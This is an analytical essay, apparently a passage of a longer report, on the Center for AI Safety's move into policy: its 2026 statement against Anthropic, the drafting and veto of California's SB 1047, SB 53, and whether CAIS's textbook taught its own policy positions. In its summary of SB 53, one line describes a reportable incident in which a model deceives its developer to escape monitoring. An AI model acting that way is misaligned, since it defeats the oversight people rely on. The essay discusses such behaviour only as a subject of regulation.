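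In Washington, the CAIS Action Fund talks mostly about national security. It describes its aim as advancing policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against threats to the country. It has also joined a coalition, led by one senator from each party, that wants to make American science ten times faster by 2030 (the CAIS Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition*). The 2023 statement had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, as important to China as to the United States. The newer language is probably more persuasive in Congress, but it fits some of Hendrycks's proposals better than others. A senator who wants to keep America ahead has an obvious reason to support export controls and model security, but much less reason to support a treaty that would slow everyone down.

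The Center for AI Safety expanded its policy work again in 2026. *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president* (2026) announced on 2 June that the center was also setting up the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington body intended to connect AI developers with the national security agencies.

CAIS explained the change in its 2023 review. It argued that neither research nor regulation alone is enough to reduce the risks from AI, and that both are needed quickly because nobody knows how fast AI will progress. The 2022 course had covered only the research.

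But the argument would have been equally valid in 2021, when Hendrycks and his co-authors called policy work essential and then set it aside, so it doesn't explain why CAIS took up the work in 2023. The most likely reason is that politicians had started to listen. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and six months later heads of AI companies were discussing regulation at the White House. A small nonprofit with scientific credentials could now get a hearing it probably wouldn't have had two years earlier.

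CAIS continued its research alongside its policy work. In 2024 its computing cluster supported 77 new papers, and its own researchers published safety tests and a method for making models harder to misuse.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. CAIS announced that day that it had "joined" a coalition in signing it (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). This understated its role, since CAIS described the statement as CAIS-led in its newsletter six days later, and the press contact is a CAIS address.

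The statement is about three times as long as the one from 2023 and makes specific accusations:

- Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself could escape human control, but is racing to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, while weakening its safety pledges.
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

CAIS concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports CAIS's reasons, which were that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

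Anthropic had defended itself on some of these points before the statement appeared. Its prospectus said that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, so the main disagreement is about whether competition excuses the race. The lobbying charge came a month after Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the company had put its published proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them that way, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and he found the terms poor.

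According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, whose work on amoral drift bears on Anthropic's structure. At least 16 of the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website had also signed in 2023, among them Krueger, who had suggested the single sentence. New allies include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which had no signers in 2023, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had publicly attacked the 2023 statement.

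As before, the coalition is broad because its members could agree that Anthropic's conduct was wrong without agreeing on what the company should do instead. The signers include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The statement urges people to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, but doesn't say whether that means refusing to buy the shares, refusing to work there or passing a law. The shares rose 17% on their first day, so investors were not noticeably deterred.

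Singling out one company is also open to criticism. The statement's introduction accepts that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but justifies the choice by saying that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. If Anthropic's claim to be a safety company is false, investors and employees who relied on it have a legitimate grievance. But a company that had never made safety pledges would have escaped this rebuke, because it would have had none to weaken. If critics mostly punish broken promises, other developers may make fewer promises.

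CAIS also has ties to a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. CAIS was advising xAI in 2023, and Devin Kim, CAIS's president since June, is a former leader there. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, signed both statements. None of this shows that xAI influenced the text, and many signers have no connection to the industry. But critics in 2023 asked what the AI companies stood to gain from CAIS's statement, and it is fair to ask the same about this one.

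In 2023 CAIS needed Dario Amodei's signature because a warning from the people building AI was harder to dismiss than one from outsiders. The statement he signed didn't commit Anthropic to anything, so CAIS could not accuse him of breaking it. To accuse the company of breaking a commitment, CAIS had to turn to Anthropic's own pledges and its prospectus.

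## The campaign for California's SB 1047 and what followed

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed CAIS's 2023 statement, which placed no obligations on them. The following year, the CAIS Action Fund helped design SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed legal duties on their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then gave it lukewarm support.

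### Who wrote it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline bill in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped develop and promote it. They were the Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that works on economic policy.

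Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described their role in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Wiener had become interested in AI risk through conversations in San Francisco. After publishing his outline, he approached the three groups, which added the technical detail. Calvin said Wiener was deeply involved and wanted to understand every part. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account comes largely from anonymous supporters of the bill, Economic Security California Action contributed the idea of a public computing cluster.

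It is unclear how much of the bill Hendrycks wrote himself. *From sci-fi to state law* (2024), an Ars Technica article reposted by Creative Collaboration, calls him the bill's "original drafter" but doesn't give a source. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, claims that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". It also quotes Calvin as saying that the Action Fund provided "technical advising" and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Both accounts could be true, since a sponsor can supply much of the wording while the senator decides what to keep. Calvin's account, which is the closest to first-hand evidence, doesn't name a drafter.

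Calvin also said that CAIS created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. His account supports the view that CAIS moved into policy work because politicians had started to listen.

### Which models it covered

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if the developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that modified a covered model became responsible for the new version if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to do so, at a cost of more than $10 million. No model met these conditions in August 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

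From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year. Only the legislature could change the cost thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation. The cost test would have become more important as computing got cheaper. Suppose $100 million bought 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and each year a dollar bought 1.32 times as much, which is the trend Hendrycks gives in the textbook. By 2029, ignoring inflation, $100 million would buy:

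10^26 × 1.32^5 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

The law would then have exempted any newly trained model below that level, even if the agency wanted to include it. Better algorithms would also have made such a model much more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024. The cost test protected small companies from a threshold they would eventually have reached, but it meant that models with dangerous abilities could become cheap enough to fall outside the law.

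### What developers would have had to do

The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere did not count.

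Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's planned tests and how they accounted for later changes to the model by other people. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

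The developer also had to be able to quickly stop training the model and shut down every copy it controlled, and had to state in its protocol when it would do so.

Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill banned release or use if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer made this judgement itself and didn't need the state's permission, unlike under the licensing scheme Anderljung and colleagues had considered.

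From January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Some of the bill's other provisions applied beyond the developer's own safety work:

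- **Whistleblowers.** A developer could not stop or punish employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers who warned the state about a violation or a dangerous model.
- **Computing clusters.** Companies that rented out very large clusters had to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. The federal proposal of January 2024 concerned only foreign customers.
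- **CalCompute.** A group of experts would plan a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, if the legislature paid for it.

CalCompute had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it gave academics and small companies something to gain from the bill.

The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to comply, but could seek a fine only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

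A company's liability under SB 1047 would have depended largely on whether it had taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Courts could have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of other developers. This comparison would have put pressure on the most careless company, but a weak protocol would have looked normal if the whole industry's protocols were weak.

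### What changed before the vote

An analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the bill as it stood on 20 March, six weeks after Wiener introduced it. The table compares that version with the final text.

| Provision | March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million |
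| Safety standard | Certify under penalty of perjury that the model has no hazardous capability, or take precautions | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division to issue standards and review certificates | A nine-member board to approve regulations |
| Audits | "As appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of development costs, excluding labour | 10% of training compute costs, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
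| Pricing | Developers and clusters publish uniform prices | No rule |

Most of these changes weakened the bill, but the rule on audits became stricter. The June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have required audits only from 2028. It also would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Wiener changed this to "reasonable care" in August, which shifted the focus from how confident a developer could be about its model to how the developer behaved.

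Anthropic had asked for several of the August amendments. It doubted that California could run a specialised AI regulator well, and Calvin thought this doubt was partly fair because the state might struggle to fund one and hire technical staff. Dropping the Frontier Model Division also saved money when California had a large budget deficit.

The Nation (2024) reports that Anthropic had also wanted the state to rely on what it called a "deterrence model". Developers would write their own safety plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. The final text was a compromise, because the state could seek a court order before harm occurred but usually had to wait until afterward to seek a fine. Waiting is a serious weakness for the reasons Hendrycks gives in his textbook, since no company could pay for a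 large enough disaster.

### Supporters and opponents

The three scientists who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks split over the bill as they had over the 2023 statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Yann LeCun of Meta opposed it. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, two other well-known AI researchers, also opposed it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Amodei wrote that the benefits of the amended version "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. Elon Musk called it a "tough call" but supported it, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. He did so even though his company xAI would probably have had to comply. However, Hendrycks was one of xAI's advisers, so the endorsement was not entirely independent of CAIS.

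The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the bill's loudest opponents. Three of the largest AI companies also opposed it, which is good evidence against critics' claim that it would help the largest companies by burdening their competitors. Some of the three companies' staff disagreed with their employers, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*

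Both sides also used polls. The page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the wording of the questions. A poll for CAIS found that 77% of Californians supported safety tests for the most powerful models. Its question mentioned attacks on the power grid and biological weapons, but none of the objections to the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% support after telling people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll that the two sides worded together found 62% in favour and 25% against. That is the most useful of the three results, though few respondents would have known much about the bill.

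### Open-weight models

Li argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development" because nobody would want to build on a model that its original developer might have to shut down (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). This was wrong about the final text, which required developers to shut down only copies they controlled, so a person who had downloaded a model could keep running it. The Assembly committee had given the same assurance in June.

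Liability was a more serious problem for developers who release their weights. The original developer's duty of reasonable care extended to modified versions, unless someone spent more than $10 million on retraining and so became the new developer. People can remove a model's safeguards for far less than that. A company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore have been unable to release the weights.

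LeCun said in July 2024 that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". This was an exaggeration, because even Llama 3.1, which Meta released later that month, was trained with less than half of the 10^26 FLOP needed for the bill to cover a model. But the bill could have stopped the open release of later, more dangerous models, so people who think the benefits of open release outweigh that danger had a good reason to oppose it.

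As Brookings points out, the May version of SB 1047 let a company alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Later thresholds for modified models fixed this flaw, at least when the changes were expensive.

### Start-ups and federal authority

Ng worried that start-ups would have to hire lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks" (KQED). Few start-ups spend $100 million training one model, so the direct cost would have fallen on large companies. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if the bill had discouraged companies such as Meta from giving away their models.

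Some opponents also claimed that founders could go to prison for mistakes. Calvin answered that perjury requires an intentional lie, and by then Wiener had removed the perjury provision. The objection that the risks were hypothetical was more reasonable in 2024, because no covered model existed yet. But the bill required safety plans before training, so it had to apply before anyone knew what the models could do.

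Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, thought the matter belonged to the federal government. Wiener agreed that Congress should handle it but didn't expect it to, citing its record on data privacy and social media. More than two years later, Congress still hasn't done so.

### The Gray Swan dispute

Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. It launched publicly in July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill. Pirate Wires accused him of a conflict of interest, since a law requiring safety tests and audits could bring Gray Swan more customers.

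Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would check whether a company had followed its plan, as an accounting firm might, and would not judge the quality of its tests. He said Gray Swan didn't intend to offer such audits. Pirate Wires objected that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools to do the testing that auditors would then check. This is a good point, because the duty to test was central to the bill.

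On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and become an unpaid adviser. It also said it had no position on SB 1047 and would never be a compliance auditor. This largely resolved the financial conflict of interest, but Hendrycks had still held the stake when he testified for the bill on 2 July, and he gave it up only after critics complained. None of this shows that he supported the bill for money. He had argued for outside testing and safety regulation in 2023, and giving up the shares suggests that the bill mattered more to him than they did.

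### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of how people used them. He thought a law that covered only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading.

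Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous. The drug-discovery program that generated designs for nerve agents in 2022 needed very little compute. But this is a reason to pass another law for small models, not to leave large ones unregulated. The March version of the bill would have covered a smaller model if developers expected it to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Wiener had dropped that clause by June, when he also added the cost test that reassured start-ups.

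The argument about use is sound for ordinary harms. A hiring program and a medical adviser need different rules, even if both run on the same model. It works less well for terrorism, because a terrorist will not follow rules about responsible use. The developer may be the only party that is both able to prevent the attack and likely to obey the law.

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a state law might be justified if Congress didn't act. Wiener complained that the governor had found the bill both too weak and too strong, and had not raised these points while there was time to change it (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024)). Astral Codex Ten blames the veto on lobbying by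 wealthy investors with ties to Newsom. The investors had access to him, but this doesn't establish that they changed his decision.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In the Assembly, that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. The deadline passed on 30 November without an override.

### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to help the state develop better rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). They included Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53, a new bill, to put its recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

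The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". It lists two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, but the Secure AI Project has replaced the CAIS Action Fund. CAIS still followed the bill closely and made the bill's passage the headline of its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. People from CAIS were also involved through other organisations. Calvin had moved to Encode, and Thomas Woodside, who ran CAIS's summer programme in 2022, co-founded the Secure AI Project.

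| Duty | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan, with no set standard |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
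| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its copies | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Customer checks at clusters | Required | No duty |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, subject to funding | Planned, subject to funding |
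| Largest fine | 10% of training compute costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A company must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must then do what it said it would. But it can choose a weak plan, or replace a strong plan with a weaker one if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law could therefore require Anthropic to explain a decision like dropping its commitments to pause, but not to keep those commitments.

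The revenue test creates another gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train an extremely powerful model before it had sold anything. It would have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but it would not need a safety plan.

Wiener made many of these concessions late, in amendments in early September 2025. The amendments removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups still opposed it or wanted further changes.

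In a few ways SB 53 goes further than SB 1047. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan or failing to publish one, even if nobody has been hurt. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

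Neither text specifically protects employees who take concerns to an outside evaluator, so the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 might have got little help from either in their dispute over communication with METR.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and does even less about small models. The threshold probably mattered less to him than what SB 1047 would have required of the companies above it, though he may instead have changed his mind after reading the working group's report.

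After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 warned that the industry would face a harsher bill next time, and so far they have been wrong. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, suggested that supporters instead split the bill into smaller parts, such as transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 53 is close to what he proposed.

### New York and the first year of SB 53

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

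Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well SB 53 worked in its first year. Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's emergency services office must publish anonymised totals for incidents every year from January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. A low incident total alone will not show whether companies were careful or failed to report incidents.

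On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills on AI audits. Under SB 813, a state agency will approve organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for the verifiers. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire auditors from January 2026, when there were few established standards for auditors to apply.

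## Whether the teaching followed the policy work

CAIS's 2022 course had no unit on governance, but its textbook had a chapter on it by May 2024. Between the two, CAIS published its statement on extinction risk, formed the Action Fund and began working on the bill SB 1047. The obvious explanation is that CAIS started to teach policy because it had started to campaign for it. If so, the teaching should have changed after the campaigning began, and the chapter should resemble the bill. Organisations with no bill to promote should also have taught less about governance.

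### The order of events

| Date | CAIS's teaching | CAIS's policy work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Announces the ML safety course, with no governance unit | |
| 20 February to 21 April 2023 | Runs the course again, still without one | |
| 30 May 2023 | | Publishes the statement on extinction risk |
| June 2023 | Publishes the overview of AI risks, with policy suggestions | |
| About July 2023 | | Forms the Action Fund |
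| September 2023 | | Senator Wiener publishes an outline bill, then asks the Action Fund for help |
| 28 September to 19 October 2023 | Contributors consult web sources for the governance chapter | |
| 7 February 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| By May 2024 | Puts the textbook online | |
| July 2024 | Begins the first course based on the textbook | Campaigns for SB 1047 in the legislature |
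| 29 September 2024 | | Governor Newsom vetoes the bill |

CAIS was still teaching the old syllabus less than six weeks before the statement. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* lists its subjects as the four pillars and the "conceptual foundations for existential risk." The overview, which included policy suggestions, came out within weeks of the statement. Hendrycks and his co-authors were probably writing it before they knew how much attention the statement would get, since it takes up 48 pages of the textbook even without most of those suggestions.

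The governance chapter is harder to date. Four of its web references have access dates between 28 September and 19 October 2023, two or three months after CAIS formed the Action Fund and about four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. So the general move into policy could have influenced the first draft, but the finished bill could not. These dates are only a rough guide, since a contributor can add a reference long before or after writing the text. One reference has an access date in August 2021, before CAIS existed, and probably came from somebody else's bibliography.

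Contributors also revised the chapter after Wiener introduced the bill. The section on stolen model weights cites a paper from March 2024, and SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models from theft. CAIS may have expanded that section partly because of the campaign. But Hendrycks had already recommended strong information security in the 2023 overview, so he could have covered the topic without the bill.

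### The chapter beside the bill

The table compares the main provisions of SB 1047's final text with what Hendrycks covers in the governance chapter.

| Provision of SB 1047 | In the chapter? | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in training compute | Yes | Stricter rules above a threshold, but in FLOP/s and with no figure |
| Threshold in training cost | No | Notes that training is getting more expensive |
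| Written safety plan | Partly | Some companies publish parts of their safety strategy |
| Tests before release | Yes | Standards could guide tests during training and before release |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Partly | Regulation could stop the release of dangerous AI, with no legal test for what counts |
| Protection against theft | Yes | A whole section on model weights |
| Ability to shut down a model | No | None |
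| Independent audits | Yes | Audits that companies commission, and compulsory ones for owners of 1,000 advanced chips |
| Incident reports to the state | No | Companies should detect break-ins, with no duty to report them |
| Whistleblower protection | No | None |
| Liability for harm | Yes | Negligence, strict liability and their limits |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | Checks to enforce export controls and sanctions |
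| Public computing cluster | No | Public ownership of AI systems, but no cluster for researchers |

Six of the thirteen provisions are in the chapter, two are partly there and five are missing. Where the chapter and the bill overlap, the details often differ. For example, the bill's checks applied to all large cloud customers, while Hendrycks is concerned with those under export controls or sanctions.

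The omissions are difficult to explain if Hendrycks wrote the chapter to support the bill. Incident reports and whistleblower protection were acceptable enough to survive in SB 53, so they would have been easy to recommend to students. He teaches fail-safes, which limit the harm when a system breaks down, in his chapter on safety engineering, but he doesn't suggest in the governance chapter that the law should require developers to have them.

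He also discusses many measures that a California bill could not enact, including export controls, immigration policy and treaties. He doesn't discuss whether an American state should regulate AI at all, which was one of the main disputes over SB 1047. In his sections on the four levers, he mentions California only as a place where AI companies have branches.

Hendrycks anticipates one of Newsom's arguments for the veto when he points out that a small model can be dangerous. His example is the drug-discovery program that researchers repurposed to design chemical weapons. He would probably have left that out if he had wanted only to promote a bill with a compute threshold.

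### Who wrote the chapter

In the acknowledgements, Hendrycks credits nine people with major contributions to the chapter, including his co-author Thomas Woodside and the researchers Lennart Heim, Robert Trager and Jonas Schuett. Nathan Calvin and Varun Krovi, who worked on policy at the Action Fund, are not among them.

Several of the nine were already specialists in AI governance, and the chapter draws on their research. The section on companies cites Schuett's work on internal audit, and the section on international agreements uses the certification plan by Trager and his colleagues. Heim was a lead author of the 2024 paper on governing computing power, which makes much the same case as the section on compute.

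The chapter also draws on older literature. Of the 37 works Hendrycks lists for it, 22 date from before 2022, the year he co-founded CAIS. The four stages of international governance, for example, come from a 2010 book on world politics. None of the 37 works is a CAIS publication, a bill or a statute.

Woodside is the clearest personal link between the teaching and the legislation. He helped write the overview and this chapter, and later co-founded the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53. His career fits the idea that CAIS's staff took up policy and then taught it. But Schuett, Trager and Heim had already made their careers in governance research, so CAIS could get a governance chapter by asking them.

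### Governance in other courses

Courses on AI governance existed before CAIS. *AI Governance Course*, a forum post from about November 2021, announced an 11-week online programme with readings, group discussions and a final project. It criticised the lack of an introduction for newcomers that was both broad and deep. Richard Ngo's general course on AI safety also had a week on governance that autumn. CAIS was therefore unusual in leaving the subject out in 2022, and its 2024 textbook brought it closer to what others were already teaching.

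The best comparison is BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*, an online course from a British nonprofit that had no part in SB 1047. The course suggested that a group of cautious countries could stay ahead in AI through export controls, information security and immigration policy. Hendrycks lists the same three measures in "Not Falling Behind", and adds intelligence collection. The course and his chapter also both cover governance within AI companies and the idea of a "CERN for AI".

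The two courses used some of the same literature. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a copy of BlueDot's reading list, includes three of the seven works Hendrycks recommends at the end of his chapter: one on verifying limits on training runs, one on international institutions and one on explosive growth. It also includes a report he cites on attracting foreign researchers. Heim wrote one of BlueDot's readings and Trager co-wrote another. None of the core readings came from CAIS.

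BlueDot's 2023 course readings covered measures that later appeared in SB 1047 but are missing from CAIS's textbook. One reading, *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested protecting whistleblowers. Schuett and Trager co-wrote it, so at least two contributors to Hendrycks's chapter knew of the proposal. Another reading, Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, called for incident reporting and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. BlueDot, which had no bill to promote, was therefore teaching more of the future bill in 2023 than CAIS, the sister charity of the bill's co-sponsor, taught in 2024.

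Later courses are weaker evidence, because their designers could have copied CAIS. *Governance* (Martinet, 2024), a chapter of the French centre CeSIA's online textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, covers compute and then governance by companies, countries and international bodies. The chapter closely resembles Hendrycks's plan but came out months later. BlueDot Impact has also since used CAIS's material, including an extract from CAIS's textbook in its *AI Safety Fundamentals* podcast. Other teachers borrowed from one another too. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a 2023 syllabus intended not to simply copy the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, which suggests that this curriculum had become a standard model.

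University courses vary more. In early 2025 Stanford offered a new course that also divided governance into organisational, national and international levels. It covered Trager's certification plan and "CERN for AI". One week was on the debate over SB 1047 and open-source AI, which Hendrycks's textbook doesn't mention. The reading list for Princeton's computer science course *AI Safety & Alignment* includes CAIS's 2023 statement but has no heading for governance. At MIT, the student group MAIA's course *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is mostly technical but covers the policy landscape.

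| Course | Date | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 2023 | Machine learning; catastrophic risks; challenges in AI safety; standards and regulations; non-proliferation; international agreements; other proposals; careers; projects |
| AI Safety Atlas, Martinet | December 2024 | Compute; critical issues; corporate, national and international governance |
| Stanford, early 2025 course | January to March 2025 | What governance is; data and copyright; evaluations; the Chinese developer DeepSeek; attacks on models; open and closed models; the US, EU and China; international frameworks; values in AI; the future |
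| Princeton | 2023 or later | Capabilities; rewards and goals; ethics; attacks on models; game theory; economics; computer security; criticism of AI risk |
| MAIA | Summer 2026 | Machine learning; trends and timelines; alignment; threat models; technical safety; policy |

Princeton's technical course still left out governance after 2023, so CAIS was not simply following a rule that everyone else had accepted. The change of audience probably mattered as much as the campaign, because many of the textbook's non-technical readers could do more about policy than about model design.

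### Can an advocate teach this fairly?

Many people who teach AI policy also help to make it. Anka Reuel, one of the main lecturers on the Stanford course, helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair, and students discussed how that code was written. Her experience was useful to them, and the course page stated her role, so they could take it into account.

The textbook discloses less about its author's role. Its biography of Hendrycks mentions that he directs CAIS and has advised the British government, but not that he was president of the Action Fund or had advised xAI. One sentence would have been enough to disclose both. The omission is easier to excuse in the version CAIS was preparing in 2023 than in the print edition, which appeared after he had publicly campaigned for SB 1047.

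The chapter itself is reasonably fair on many questions. Hendrycks gives substantial arguments against explosive growth, sets out the dangers of both open and restricted models, and raises objections to each option for military AI. He also discusses the risks of trying to stay ahead of other countries before recommending ways to do it.

The treatment of regulation is more one-sided. Hendrycks covers reasons why government action might be too weak: under-resourced agencies, regulatory capture and the limits of liability, which he thinks may impose "too few penalties too late". The section on national governance does not discuss compliance costs, the burden on small companies or the risk that lawmakers will write bad rules by acting too early. *Frontier AI Regulation* raises all three problems, even though it argues for regulation.

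The section on compute has a similar gap. Hendrycks acknowledges that more efficient algorithms or a less concentrated chip industry would make compute harder to govern, but he treats the 2022 American controls on chip exports as proof that governments can control chips. He doesn't ask whether smugglers evaded the controls or whether China would respond by making its own chips. None of the seven works he recommends argues at length against regulating frontier models.

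A student who had read only this chapter could follow Newsom's point about small models and some of the case for open release, but would be poorly prepared for Andrew Ng's argument that the bill would burden start-ups, or for the objection that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. A textbook on policy should explain these arguments, whether or not Hendrycks agrees with them.

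In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, another Stanford course, from autumn 2025, Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025) assign two opposing works for the first class. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses human abilities, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Students must come ready to say whether each argument is plausible and what the alternatives are. Those outside the law school also write a philosophy essay, prepare a policy memo in a group and design a test for a risk such as deception by an AI model.

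That format takes more work than CAIS's short review questions, and a ten-week university course has time for it. CAIS could still make its own course fairer by adding a week on SB 1047. Students could read Newsom's veto message alongside Wiener's reply and argue about a real decision, and the Action Fund's staff could explain their choices.

### Reviews and results

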